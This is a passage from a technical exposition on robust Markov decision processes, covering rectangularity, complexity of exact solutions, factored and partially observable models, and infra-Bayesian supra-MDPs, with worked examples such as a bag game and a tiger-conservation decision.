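In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem relaxed the condition to *s-rectangularity*, under which nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. The version used so far, in which nature chooses separately for every state and action, is called *(s,a)-rectangularity*.

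Grand-Clément's three-state example becomes s-rectangular if one unknown $p$ between 0.4 and 0.7 governs both actions at the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Always taking the first action guarantees a chance of only 0.4, and always taking the second guarantees 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=0.5$$

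whatever $p$ is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin raises the guaranteed value of the start from 1.89 to 2.37. Optimal policies may therefore have to randomise, and the Bellman equation has to maximise over distributions $\pi$ on the actions:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here each element of $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is a table with one row for each action. The coin helps only if nature chooses $p$ before the coin lands. If nature saw the action first, it would choose 0.4 after the first action and 0.7 after the second, and the model would be (s,a)-rectangular again. In practice, as Grand-Clément notes, a physician may also find it hard to explain why a random number decided a patient's treatment.

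When different states depend on the same unknowns, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general. The bag game can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". Each variable gets its own bag, whose share of red balls can be anything from 0 to 1, and each clause becomes a linear constraint on the shares, here $p_x+(1-p_y)+p_z\ge1$. A player picks a bag at random and wins by drawing red and then white, so nature can reduce the chance of winning to zero only by making every share 0 or 1. The worst case is therefore zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

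The proof relies on many constraints that link the bags. Kumar and colleagues point out that such hardness proofs do not carry over to sets with a single shared error budget. They write such a set as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among states and actions, and use this structure to search for the worst case. Their method clearly outperformed brute force in experiments. However, the lack of a hardness proof does not show that a fast exact algorithm exists.

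Shared unknowns can also make memory valuable. Suppose the bag's share of red is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the player bets on the colour of the second ball. A stationary policy ignores the first ball and guarantees at most a 0.5 chance of winning. Betting on the first ball's colour wins with probability $0.2^2+0.8^2=0.68$. If every share between 0.2 and 0.8 is possible, nature can choose 0.5 and remove this advantage. The advantage returns if there is a second prize for drawing two different colours in the next two draws, because a share of 0.5 makes that prize most likely. The player who remembers the first colour then wins one prize on average whatever the share, while the best stationary policy guarantees an average of only 0.82.

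### Why only rectangular sets fit the recursion

Researchers have looked for wider classes of sets that still allow dynamic programming. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a fixed-point equation of this kind can give the worst-case value of every policy for every possible reward only if the set is s-rectangular, which includes the (s,a)-rectangular case.

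Their proof depends on what they call simultaneous solvability. The recursion solves a separate minimisation for each state, and its answer is correct only if one member of the set solves all of them. In the bag game, the minimum is at $p=0.2$ for the first draw and $p=0.8$ for the second, and no single bag has both. If the player needed two red balls instead, $p=0.2$ would be the worst case for both draws, and the recursion would correctly return 0.04. So when a set is not rectangular, the recursion may give the correct answer for some rewards, but it will give the wrong answer for others.

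The best-known attempt to go further is the factor model in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018), which later work calls *r-rectangular*. For example, suppose a machine burns two fuels in known proportions that depend on its state and on the action. Each fuel has an unknown distribution over the machine's next state, $w_1$ for the first and $w_2$ for the second. If an action burns a mix of 70% first fuel and 30% second, its transition distribution is $0.7\,w_1+0.3\,w_2$. Nature chooses $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately, but the same two distributions apply in every state.

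Dynamic programming works for this model when rewards depend only on the current state and action. The same next conditions are then bad whatever the current state, so the same $w_1$ is worst for every state. If rewards also depend on the next state, the worst $w_1$ can differ between states. Suppose an insurer pays more than a breakdown costs while the machine is new, and nothing once it is old. A fuel that causes breakdowns is then the worst case for an old machine and the best for a new one.

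Where the recursion does work, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the smallest rectangular set containing the factor model gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value. This weakens the main reason for using the model, which was to avoid the cautious results that rectangular sets give. Factor models may still help with estimation, because an engineer can pool records from all states to estimate the two fuel distributions. This should give narrower sets than estimating every transition separately.

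### Exact solutions and their cost

Value iteration quickly approximates the solution of an (s,a)-rectangular problem, but until 2026 it was unclear how hard the problem was to solve exactly for common sets. An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if its number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the problem, here the numbers of states and actions, and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Its intermediate numbers must also stay reasonably short. In 2011, Yinyu Ye found such an algorithm for ordinary decision processes with a fixed discount factor.

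Robust problems are harder because nature has many options. If 20 next states each have probability 0.05, and each probability may change by up to 0.01, the set has 184,756 vertices. Treating every vertex as a move in a game gives an exponentially large game, so known results about games do not settle whether policy iteration is strongly polynomial. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that it is for $L_\infty$ sets. They measure progress by the amounts of probability that nature moves between states, and rely on a lemma about the leading binary digits of sums and differences. Soon afterwards, Aletheia, a mathematics agent built by Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of the theorem behind the lemma.

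*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, May 2026) extended the result to $L_1$ sets and tightened the earlier bound. For $n$ states, $m$ actions and a fixed discount factor, the operator's policy changes at most on the order of $nm$ times. Evaluating each policy takes on the order of $n^3\log^2 n$ rounds in which nature improves its reply.

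$L_2$ sets differ because their worst cases contain square roots. For example, the exact value in the table of worst distributions is $75-0.1\sqrt{218.75}$. With many states, deciding whether a policy reaches a given threshold can require comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. The two can agree to many digits, and computer scientists have sought a polynomial-time method for such comparisons since 1976. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues prove that the robust problem is at least as hard as this comparison for $L_2$, and at least as hard as the corresponding comparison with higher roots for $L_3$, $L_4$ and so on. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, and it applies only to computing exact answers.

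*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* covers sets described by linear inequalities, the form White and Eldeib used. The table lists its results alongside the others.

| Uncertainty set | Exact solution |
|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ | strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| (s,a)-rectangular, linear inequalities | polynomial for a fixed discount factor; in NP if the factor is part of the input |
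| (s,a)-rectangular, $L_2$, $L_3$ and so on | at least as hard as comparing sums of roots |
| s-rectangular, linear inequalities | solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| General convex sets | NP-hard even for evaluating one policy |

This result depends on a fixed discount factor, because the bound on the number of policy changes contains the factor $\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$, which is about 22 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 460 for $\gamma=0.99$. An algorithm that stayed polynomial for every discount factor would also solve *parity games*, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether that is possible is a long-standing open question.

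## Decision processes with many variables or hidden states

Exact robust methods take longer as the number of states grows, and a realistic system can have very many states. A network of 22 computers, each either up or down, has more than four million. Solving the robust Bellman equation requires finding a worst case for every state and action. The equation also assumes that the operator can see the current state, but in practice the operator may have only a sensor reading. Researchers have extended robust decision processes to deal with both problems.

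### A credal network for the transitions

Delgado, Sanner and de Barros (2011), in *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, describe each state by a list of yes-or-no variables and the transitions by a *dynamic credal network*. The network has one layer of variables for the present step and another for the next, with arrows to each later variable from the present variables that affect it, called its parents. Each later variable has a table for every action, and the entries may contain unknown numbers subject to linear constraints. A variable with two parents needs only four rows per action, however many other variables there are.

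One of their test problems is a ring of computers. In the two-computer version, the operator can reboot one computer or neither at each step. A rebooted computer is always up at the next step. Without a reboot, computer $i$ stays up with probability $p_i$ if the other is up and $p_i/2$ if the other is down. If computer $i$ is down, it recovers with probability $r_i$ if the other is up and $r_i/2$ if both are down. The constraints are $0.85+r_i\le p_i\le0.95$, so $p_i$ lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and $r_i$ between 0 and 0.10. Each step with both computers up earns a reward of 1.

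If both are up and the operator leaves them alone, both stay up with probability $p_1p_2$. This product of two unknowns makes the worst case harder to find than before. For next states $x'$ with values $V(x')$, nature has to minimise

$$\sum_{x'}V(x')\prod_i P(x'_i\mid\text{parents of }x'_i),$$

which is no longer linear in the unknowns. It is *multilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each unknown when the others are held fixed. Delgado and colleagues ensure this by allowing each unknown to appear in only one variable's table, so that no unknown is ever multiplied by itself.

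If every unknown has its own interval, checking the end points is enough, as it was for the pump. But if the constraints also link unknowns, the minimum may not be at a vertex. Suppose $p_1$ and $p_2$ both lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and differ by at most 0.1, and the operator earns a reward when the two computers are in the same condition. The chance of this is $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Its smallest value at a vertex is 0.54, but at $p_1=0.55$ and $p_2=0.45$ it is 0.495. A linear program cannot find this minimum, so the algorithm needs a slower nonlinear solver.

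The number $p_1$ applies when both computers are up and when only the first is up, but the algorithm minimises separately in each state. If $p_1$ must be the same in both states, the set is not rectangular and the computed value may be too low.

### One solver call for many states

An *algebraic decision diagram* stores a function of yes-or-no variables as a graph. To look up a value, a program starts at the top and follows one branch or the other at each variable until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. States with the same value can share a leaf, and the diagram skips variables that make no difference. Delgado and colleagues allow the leaves to hold expressions such as $p_1p_2$. Each pass of their exact algorithm, SPUDD-IP, does the following for every action:

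1. Start with the diagram of next-step values. For each variable in turn, multiply by its table and sum over its two possible values.
2. Call the solver once for each distinct expression in the leaves, and replace the expression with its minimum.
3. Multiply by the discount factor and add the reward.

The pass ends by taking the best action in every state. In the ring of two computers, suppose the next step is the last. Leaving both alone then gives the expressions $p_1p_2$, $p_1r_2/2$, $r_1p_2/2$ and $r_1r_2/4$ for the four states. The minimum is 0.7225 for the first and 0 for the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving both alone when they are up has a value of $1+0.9\times0.7225\approx1.65$. Rebooting one has a higher value, $1+0.9\times0.85\approx1.77$, because only the other can then fail and a reboot has no penalty in this model. The diagram saves solver calls when many states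 share an expression, but all four differ here, so it saves none.

Two approximate versions reduce the work further. APRICODD-IP merges similar leaves in the value diagram, so that 9 and 10 might both become 9.5. Objective-IP simplifies the expressions before they go to the solver, replacing a term with the midpoint of its range. The product $p_1p_2$ lies between 0.7225 and 0.9025, so replacing it with 0.8125 causes an error of at most 0.09. If all the terms in a leaf become constants, the leaf needs no solver call. Delgado and colleagues prove that the total error from replacing several terms is at most the sum of their individual errors. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ per pass gives a final error of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\varepsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9.

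### Which problems became easier

The experiments compared SPUDD-IP with ordinary robust value iteration, which treats each state separately. In the factory problem, an agent shapes, paints and joins two parts, and the success rate of bolting is uncertain. In the traffic problem, the agent controls the lights at a junction where the rates at which cars arrive and turn are uncertain.

| Problem | Yes-or-no variables | States | Gain from SPUDD-IP |
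|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 19 to 22 | 524,288 to 4,194,304 | up to about 100 times faster |
| Traffic | 10 to 14 | 1,024 to 16,384 | up to about 100 times faster |
| Computer networks | 6 to 8 | 64 to 256 | none |

Five runs failed to finish within five hours. The number of states predicted running time poorly. With a tolerance of 10%, both approximate methods solved the largest factory problem within ten minutes, but APRICODD-IP needed about three hours for a ring of nine computers, which has only 512 states. Running time depended mainly on the number of solver calls, some of which took a tenth of a second. Solving the smallest traffic problem exactly required more than 20,000 calls. Objective-IP reached the same accuracy as APRICODD-IP in as little as a tenth of the time.

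In *Using mathematical programming to solve Factored Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Probabilities*, Delgado, de Barros and colleagues instead approximate the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions. In the 2011 comparison, this method usually took seconds when it finished, but it solved only one of the three factory problems within ten hours. Its errors were at least two to three times those of Objective-IP and had no guaranteed bound. Solving for the best case can be easier than solving for the worst case. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) finds an optimistic solution exactly with an efficient linear program.

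Splitting the state into variables also helps with estimation. As Schnitzer, Abate and Parker note in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), a guarantee for the whole model has to divide its permitted chance of error among all the distributions being estimated. Ten computers in a one-way ring have 1,024 states and 11 actions, so there are 11,264 distributions. An overall error chance of 5% leaves about 0.0004% for each. With one variable per computer, the model has only 40 unknown rows, which leaves 0.125% for each, and records from many different states can be used to estimate each row. The larger error chance per row and the shared records both allow narrower sets from the same data.

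### Robust POMDPs

In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the state. If the probabilities are exact, the agent can use Bayes' rule to compute a *belief*, the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done. The belief contains all the information from the past that matters for future rewards, so the agent can plan as if the belief were the state.

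A *robust POMDP* allows a set of transition probabilities. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, define it using states, actions, observations, rewards and a set of permitted values for the unknown numbers. The agent's policy $\pi$ depends on its own observations and actions. Nature's policy $\theta$ depends on what nature observes, and the agent's best guaranteed value is

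$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{\theta}\ E^{\pi,\theta}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr].$$

Uncertain observation probabilities need no separate treatment, because one can include the observation in the state. Some infra-Bayesian hypotheses are equivalent to such models.

The agent can no longer compute a single belief, since that would require knowing nature's choices. The definition must also specify when those choices become binding, which Bovy and colleagues call *stickiness*, and whether nature chooses before or after seeing the agent's current action. The extremes are an adversary that must keep to one choice and one that can always change it, but there are cases in between. For example, if a delivery drone flies over a city that is still deciding where to put monitors in its no-fly zones, the chance of detection is open at first and becomes fixed later.

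### A bag with an unreadable label

Suppose a player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two bags and wins 1 for a correct guess. In bag 1, 80% of the balls are red. The share $q$ of red balls in bag 2 is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. In half of all games, the player can read the label and it says bag 2. In the other half, the label is unreadable and the two bags are equally likely.

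If nature fixes $q$ before the game, the player can guarantee a 0.575 chance of winning by betting on red whenever the label is unreadable and only a quarter of the time when it reads "bag 2". The chance of winning is $0.4+0.5q$ with an unreadable label and $0.75-0.5q$ with a readable one, so the average is 0.575 for every $q$. No policy can guarantee more, because 0.575 is the best the player can do against $q=0.5$.

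If nature chooses $q$ after learning whether the player could read the label, it can choose 0.5 when the label was readable and 0.2 when it was not. Red and white are then equally likely in both cases, so every policy wins half the time. If nature also sees the bet before choosing, it chooses 0.2 against a bet on red and 0.8 against a bet on white, and the best guarantee falls to 0.35. The table compares these values with those for a player who always knows the bag.

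| When nature chooses $q$ | Player always knows the bag | Label unreadable half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| After the label appears, before the bet | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| After the bet | 0.350 | 0.350 |

When the player knows the bag, $q=0.5$ is always nature's best choice before the bet, so nature loses nothing by committing to it early. When the label may be unreadable, the best $q$ for the same bag depends on what the player knows, but a nature that commits early must use one $q$ for both situations.

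### What stays the same under full observation

Grand-Clément compares three adversaries in fully observed processes: one that chooses before seeing the current state, one that sees the state, and one that also sees the action. Under (s,a)-rectangularity they are equally powerful, because even the first can specify a separate distribution for every state and action. Under s-rectangularity, seeing the state still gives no advantage, but seeing the action can, as the table's last row shows. As before, if the set is convex and rectangular, the infinite-horizon discounted value is the same whether the adversary's choices are fixed or can change.

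Without rectangularity, even these equalities can fail. Suppose one matrix sends every state to state 0 and another sends every state to state 1, and the adversary may use either matrix or any mixture of them. The agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. An adversary that alternates between the two matrices can keep the agent from ever earning anything, but one that must keep to a single matrix cannot. If the adversary must choose before seeing the state, it faces a POMDP, and Grand-Clément shows that it can base its choices on its belief about the state.

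When states are hidden, whether nature must commit to its choices can change the value even under (s,a)-rectangularity. Suppose the host draws the ball and covers it before the player bets. The draw then depends only on the bag, so no unknown number links different states or actions, but the values are still 0.575 and 0.5. Bovy and colleagues give an (s,a)-rectangular example where the value is 66⅔ if nature commits at the start and 65½ if it never has to. In a larger example without full rectangularity, the corresponding values are 74.0 and 70.8, and a rule that makes a choice binding only once it might have affected a transition gives 71.9.

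In their simplest example of the order of play, the agent fully observes the state. One unknown number governs two opposite actions, as in the earlier three-state process where a coin toss helped. The agent can guarantee 150 if nature chooses first, but only 30 if nature sees the action first. They also show that the order can matter when different actions have separate unknowns, if nature's first choice is binding. Nature can then see the agent's first action before committing to all later probabilities.

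### Robust POMDPs as games

Bovy and colleagues translate every robust POMDP into a zero-sum game in which both players may have incomplete information. The agent and nature take turns, and each state of the game records the choices that already bind nature. Every pair of policies has the same value in the game as in the original model. The game has finitely many states if no choice is ever binding, but if the first choice is binding, each of its infinitely many possible values leads to a different continuation.

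With a finite horizon, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating, so the agent has an optimal policy even without rectangularity. Nature has infinitely many moves, so standard theorems do not apply and the proof uses results on convex games. Nature may need to randomise, as it does in the larger example. Bovy and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium always exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

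### Solution methods and their assumptions

Hideaki Itoh and Kiyohiko Nakamura studied POMDPs with imprecise probabilities in 2007. They accepted any policy that is optimal for at least one permitted choice of the probabilities, and used this freedom to reduce computation. Takayuki Osogami's robust POMDP of 2015 instead optimizes for the worst case. Osogami proved that the robust value is a convex function of the belief, which makes a form of value iteration possible.

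According to Bovy and colleagues, Osogami's method lets nature make a new choice after seeing each action, while the methods of Marnix Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) make nature commit before the agent acts. Two correct programs can therefore return different values for the same intervals. Soroush Saghafian's 2018 paper defines the problem with one fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm allows a new choice at every step.

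*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes that finding an optimal policy is undecidable in the worst case, even for ordinary POMDPs. Many methods therefore look for a *finite-state controller*, a policy with limited memory. A fixed controller turns a robust POMDP into an imprecise Markov chain whose states are pairs of a hidden state and a memory state. The worst case is easy to compute if nature can choose separately for each pair, but this lets nature react to the controller's memory. In the bag game, the policy that guarantees 0.575 against a fixed $q$ gets only 0.425 under this calculation.

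Maris Galesloot and colleagues (2025) alternate between finding probabilities under which the current controller performs badly and training a neural network to produce a controller that performs better under them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers models in which the true POMDP is one unknown member of a set, so nature's choice is fixed.

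Other recent work uses the connection with games. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) applies it to goals about infinite sequences of events, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (October 2026) establishes an equivalence for reward objectives that preserves probability distributions as well as expected values, which matters for criteria such as variance.

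## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses as set-valued decision processes

Infra-Bayesianism uses decision processes with set-valued transitions, both fully and partially observed, as a learning agent's hypotheses about how the world may respond to its actions. It has its own names for these processes. Brittany Gelb introduces the processes in the essay sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), using the example of a group that looks after a population of Sumatran tigers.

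### Whether to manage the tigers

Each year the group knows whether the local tigers are extant or extinct, and extinction is permanent. It can manage the population by preventing poaching, or do nothing and spend the money elsewhere. With management, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.06. Without management, the risk depends on how well connected the groups of tigers are, which is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey. The best estimates are 0.2 at 25% connectivity and 0.08 at 50%, so Gelb allows any risk between 0.08 and 0.2.

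Gelb's example leaves the losses open. Suppose that each year after extinction costs 1, each year of management costs 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Extinction then costs $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ in total. If an action costs $c$ a year and carries a risk $p$, always taking it has a total cost $C$ that satisfies

$$C=c+0.9\,\bigl[10p+(1-p)\,C\bigr],\qquad\text{so}\qquad C=\frac{c+9p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

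Managing gives a loss of 5.45. Doing nothing gives a loss of 4.19 if the risk is always 0.08 and 6.43 if it is always 0.2. Infra-Bayesian agents follow the *minimax* rule, choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Under this rule, the group manages. Doing nothing would give a smaller loss at any fixed risk below about 0.133.

This is the decision about the machine that can run hard or gently, with losses in place of rewards. Changing the signs in the robust Bellman equation gives

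$$C(s)=\min_a\Bigl\{L(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\theta(s')\,C(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $L(s,a)$ is the loss for the current year and $T(s,a)$ is the credal set for the next state. Satia and Lave's 1973 algorithm would solve it.

If the group plans for a limited number of years, the recursion works backwards from the last year. The table gives the cost of taking each action this year and making the best choices afterwards.

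| Years left | Manage | Do nothing, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | nothing |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | nothing |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.47 | nothing |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | nothing |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.21 | manage |

With more than five years left, the group also manages. Near the end, too few years remain for extinction to cost much.

Gelb's essay omits the running loss from the finite-horizon recursion, so $L(s,a)$ counts only in the final year. This is correct when only the final state matters. In the tiger example, however, managing would add no loss until the last year, so the group would choose to manage with two years left, for a loss of 0.35 instead of 0.18. The accompanying *Proof section to crisp supra decision processes*, which covers the infinite-horizon case, includes every year's loss and multiplies the total by $1-\gamma$ to keep it between 0 and 1, which turns 5.45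 into 0.545.

### From a decision process to a set of environments

Gelb calls a model of this kind a *crisp supra-MDP*. It has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a loss for each state and action, a discount factor, and a rule $T$ that gives a credal set over the next state for each state and action. Only $T$ distinguishes it from an ordinary Markov decision process. "Supra" refers to the supremum, because the agent judges a policy by its largest expected loss, and "crisp" means that the model uses plain credal sets rather than the more general objects of the wider theory. A crisp supra-MDP is therefore an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP stated in terms of losses.

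A hypothesis about the world has to cover everything that could happen after any history. To turn the decision process into such a hypothesis, Gelb defines a *copolicy*, which is a policy for nature. Given the history of states and actions and the agent's new action, a copolicy picks one distribution from the credal set for the current state and that action. For example, a copolicy could set the risk in a neglected year to 0.08 if the group managed the year before and to 0.2 if it did not. Appel and Kosoy call the same object a *selection*.

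If the agent observes the state, as the tiger group does, a copolicy is an environment, since it gives the distribution of the next observation after every history and action. The hypothesis then takes three steps to build:

1. Collect the environments given by all the copolicies.
2. For a policy $\pi$, find the distribution over complete histories that each environment $\mu$ produces. Call it $\mu^\pi$.
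3. Take the closed convex hull of these distributions.

The result is a *crisp causal law*, a map $\Lambda$ that assigns a credal set of histories to every policy:

$$\Lambda(\pi)=\overline{\operatorname{conv}}\,\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal{E}\},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments. Any set of environments generates a law in this way, whether or not it comes from a supra-MDP. Over two years, the tiger model gives the following ranges.

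| Plan while tigers survive | Extinct in year 1 | Extinct in year 2 | Still extant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage, manage | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.884 |
| Manage, nothing | 0.06 | 0.075 to 0.188 | 0.752 to 0.865 |
| Nothing, manage | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.048 to 0.055 | 0.752 to 0.865 |
| Nothing, nothing | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.064 to 0.184 | 0.640 to 0.846 |

The law assigns a single distribution to the plan of always managing, a line segment to each mixed plan, and a four-cornered region to the plan of doing nothing.

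The credal set depends only on the current state and action, but the copolicy can depend on the whole history. So if the agent's policy assigns one action to each state, the result is an imprecise Markov chain under the history-dependent reading. If the risk were one fixed number $p$, the chance of extinction in exactly the second neglected year would be $p(1-p)$, which lies between 0.074 and 0.16. The range in the table is wider because the risk may change between years. Letting the risk also depend on the history makes no further difference for the tigers, because under a given plan only one history leaves any of them alive. It can matter when several histories lead to the same state, as it did when the dispatcher wanted the van in the same garage on nights 1 and 3.

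Diffractor treats the law as the hypothesis, rather than the set of environments, because adding an environment to a set can be undetectable. Suppose an agent decides once whether to press a switch, and the set contains two environments, one in which a lamp is always on and one in which it is always off. Now add a third, in which the lamp is on exactly if the agent presses the switch. An agent that presses sees what it would see if the lamp were always on, and an agent that does not press sees what it would see if the lamp were always off. The third environment therefore changes no policy's set of possible outcomes, so both sets generate the same law.

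The example assumes that policies are deterministic, as the infra-Bayesian definitions usually do. As Diffractor argues, a randomising policy presupposes random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. An agent that has a coin can treat tossing it as another action. In Grand-Clément's three-state process, the coin guaranteed an even chance of reaching the good state, but if nature can see how the coin lands, the credal set for a toss gives that state a probability between 0.35 and 0.65. The modeller therefore has to state how much nature can observe or influence the coin.

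### A stationary policy is enough

Appel and Kosoy proved that a crisp supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Their argument in the *proof section to crisp supra decision processes* starts from any optimal policy and changes it after $n$ steps to the policy that is best from the state then reached. To compare the two, it writes the worst-case loss in nested form,

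$$\max_{\theta\in\Lambda(\pi)}E_\theta[L]=\max_{\theta_1}E_{\theta_1}\Bigl[\max_{\theta_2}E_{\theta_2}[L]\Bigr],$$

where $\theta_1$ covers the first $n$ steps and $\theta_2$ covers what follows each possible history. The change cannot increase the inner maximum, so it cannot increase the whole. Making the change at every step in turn produces a stationary policy.

Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui had already proved the corresponding result for rewards. Both versions rely on rectangularity. The nested form lets nature choose a separate $\theta_2$ after every history, as copolicies can. The proof section states the identity for crisp causal laws in general, but it can fail at that level of generality.

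### A law that no supra-MDP can express

Suppose a biologist is sure that the extinction risk without management, $p$, is the same every year, but knows only that it lies between 0.08 and 0.2. Each value of $p$ gives one environment, and together these environments generate a crisp causal law. Under the plan of doing nothing, the largest chance of extinction in exactly the second year is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. The nested calculation would use 0.08 for the first year and 0.2 for the second, giving $0.92\times0.2=0.184$.

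No supra-MDP whose state the group can work out from its records generates this law. The law allows a risk of 0.08 in the first year, and it separately allows a risk of 0.2 in the second year if tigers survive the first. A supra-MDP would have to include both numbers in the relevant credal sets, so some copolicy would use 0.08 in the first year and 0.2 in the second. The biologist's law rules out that sequence, because a first-year risk of 0.08 requires the same risk in the second year.

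Adding more information to the state does not help. Even if the group recorded, for instance, how long it had neglected the tigers and let the credal set depend on that number, nature would still choose separately each year. In the terminology of robust decision processes, the biologist's set of environments is not rectangular.

### Moving the unknown into a hidden state

The biologist's law can be expressed if part of the state is hidden. Suppose the state consists of the number $p$ and whether the tigers are extinct, and the group sees only whether they are extinct. Nature chooses $p$ before the first year, and every transition after that has an exact probability.

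This model is a *crisp supra-POMDP*, which adds two things to a supra-MDP. An observation rule gives what the agent sees in each state, and a credal set describes the initial state. As with robust POMDPs, the observation rule can be deterministic. Copolicies now consult the history of states, including the parts that the agent cannot see. Gelb shows that every crisp causal law $\Lambda$ comes from such a process:

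1. Collect every environment $\mu$ compatible with the law, which means that $\mu^\pi$ belongs to $\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$.
2. Let each state be a pair $(\mu,h)$, where $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far.
3. Let the initial credal set contain every distribution over the pairs with an empty history.
4. In state $(\mu,h)$, after action $a$, draw an observation $o$ from $\mu(h,a)$ and move to the pair of $\mu$ and the extended history.
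5. Show the agent only $o$.

Nature makes choices only in step 3. The process gives back the original law for every policy $\pi$. If nature starts with one environment, the outcome distribution is $\mu^\pi$, which lies in $\Lambda(\pi)$ by step 1. If nature starts with a mixture, the outcome distribution is a mixture of such distributions, which also lies in $\Lambda(\pi)$ because the set is convex and closed. The process also produces every distribution in $\Lambda(\pi)$, since the environments that generated the law are all compatible with it.

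In the other direction, every crisp supra-POMDP generates a law through its copolicies. Different processes can generate the same law, as the biologist's small model and the general construction do. Translating a process into a law and back can therefore produce a far larger process than the original.

The construction does not help with computation. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^{10}$ possible histories after ten steps, about a million, and each is paired with infinitely many environments. The construction does settle what the hypotheses can express. Silver's game with the two mice that look alike is a supra-POMDP of this kind if the player assigns no weights to the two possible mice, since the mouse's identity is a hidden part of the state that never changes.

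It also bears on when nature's choices become binding, which differs among methods for robust POMDPs. Under a copolicy, nature may choose again at every step, after seeing the agent's action. A modeller who wants nature to commit at the start can store the choice in the hidden state, as the biologist did. In the bag game, storing the unknown share of red balls in the hidden state gives the version in which nature chooses before the game. The same definition covers both kinds of nature, so the modeller has to specify which is meant.

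### Merging three states into two

Gelb also uses supra-MDPs to simplify a model that is too large or too detailed to learn. Suppose the surviving tigers are in one of two conditions, connected or fragmented, and the group cannot tell which. If the group does nothing, the condition changes from year to year with the following probabilities.

| From | To connected | To fragmented | To extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
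| Connected | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Fragmented | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Management reduces the risk of extinction to 0.06 in both conditions, and surviving tigers then stay in the same condition.

A *coarsening* is a map $c$ that sends several detailed states to one coarse state. Here it sends connected and fragmented to "extant" and leaves "extinct" alone. The credal set for a coarse state $s$ comes from the distributions of all the detailed states behind it:

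$$\tilde T(s,a)=c_*\Bigl(\overline{\operatorname{conv}}\,\{T(s',a):c(s')=s\}\Bigr),$$

where $c_*$ adds up the probabilities of states that $c$ merges. For doing nothing, the two rows of the table give extinction risks of 0.08 and 0.2, and the convex hull supplies everything between. For management both rows give 0.06. The result is the original tiger model.

A guarantee for the coarse model also holds in the detailed one. Suppose the tigers start connected and the group does nothing. The risk in the first year is 0.08. If the tigers survive, the chance that they are still connected is $0.62/0.92\approx0.67$, so the risk in the second year is about $0.67\times0.08+0.33\times0.20\approx0.12$. After another year of survival it is about 0.14. Each risk is an average of 0.08 and 0.20, weighted by the chances of the two conditions given the record so far. These averages belong to the credal set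 because it is convex.

The detailed process, seen through the coarse states, therefore behaves like one of the copolicies, so a bound that holds for every copolicy also holds for it. The copolicies must be able to depend on history because the merged process has no fixed extinction risk, even though the detailed one is an ordinary Markov chain. The argument also requires the merged states to have equal losses, or the coarse model to use the largest of their losses.

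For the tigers, the coarse model recommends management and guarantees a cost of at most 5.45. Someone who could see the condition would manage only when the tigers are fragmented, at a cost of 4.96 from the connected state and 5.45 from the fragmented one. The group gives up 0.49 from the connected state, but doesn't need to estimate how often the condition changes. A learner whose hypotheses leave out the three-state model can still include the two-state model, which is true.

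### Bounded-parameter processes

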